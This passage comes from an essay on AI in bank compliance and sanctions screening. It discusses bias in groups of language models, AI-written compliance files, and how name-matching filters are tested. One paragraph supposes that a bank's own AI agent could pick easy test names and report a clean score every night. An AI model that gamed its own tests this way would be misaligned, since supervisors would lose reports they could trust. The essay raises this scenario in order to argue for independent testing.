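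The figures are not estimates for a real bank, because the simulation's components were formulas rather than language models and its monitor measured the gap without error. The simulation also does not prove that the problem requires many agents. A single component using the same formula would tend to approve fewer people with thin files, and comparing its approval rates for the two groups would reveal this. The local check missed the disparity because it started from scores that already included the penalty.

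In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three language models discuss a person's income or credit risk and agree on an answer. On the income task, the models in one group had accuracy gaps between men and women of 10.8, 10.9 and 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone. Together, their gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on how they discussed the cases. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members working alone.

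The income test covered only 488 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Across all the groups of models, most measures of bias typically fell slightly, but a few rose severalfold. A bank that plans to use such a group should therefore test it as a whole, even if each model has passed on its own.

### Cheap documents and cheap tests

Critics can argue that AI makes documents less useful as evidence because a careless bank can now write as well as a careful one. Suppose 80% of banks have an effective filter, and that without AI, 90% of those banks and 40% of the rest could produce a convincing file. A supervisor who sees a convincing file can then be 90% sure that the filter works. If AI raises both rates to 95%, the supervisor can be only 80% sure, the same as before reading the file.

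Using AI to write compliance documents is not itself a sign of a weak control. The OCC, for example, used AI to draft its own framework for examiners. The information lost when banks use AI also depends on how informative their files were before. If banks with weak filters had always written files as good as other banks' files, AI would cause no loss of information.

The best reply is that AI also makes testing cheaper. With an AI assistant, Huyut generated thousands of artificial customers and had three models each review 7,383 alerts. A bank could run a similar test every night. Test results also keep their value as evidence better than written documents do, because good writing can't help a filter recognise a name.

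But running tests already took little time with conventional filters. Fuzzy matching could compare 300 names with a list of 3,088 in about 16 seconds at the speed Allen and Hatfield measured. Much of the effort goes into choosing realistic variants and checking the answers. Allen and Hatfield had GPT-4o write variants in batches of about 25 so that they could review them, and this work limited them to ten countries. In Huyut's study, a mistake affecting 21 of 12,200 customers reversed the safety result.

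The reply therefore works best when someone independent chooses the cases and checks the answers. If a bank's own agent writes the test names, runs them and reports the score, it could produce a clean report every night using only names the filter already catches.

### Real customers and rare matches

Live screening differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results. The researchers gave their systems complete records, while a bank may cut off surnames or lose records before screening begins. Half of Allen and Hatfield's pairs were true matches, as were about a tenth of Huyut's customers, but only one customer in 20,000 at the hypothetical bank is a designated person, so the share of alerts that proved true in these tests can't predict the share at a bank. The tests also didn't include people who were adapting their behaviour to avoid detection.

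Huyut used fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may do better. Human analysts did not review the same alerts, so it is unclear whether a model that misses 2% of listed people would be better or worse than the staff it replaced.

Torres and colleagues suggest running a new system in the background on a bank's past alerts before it makes real decisions. This would show how the system handles messy records and how often it disagrees with analysts, but would reveal much less about missed matches. The FCA found it common for a firm's analysts to have confirmed no true match. At such a firm, a model that closed every customer alert would agree perfectly with the analysts' final decisions.
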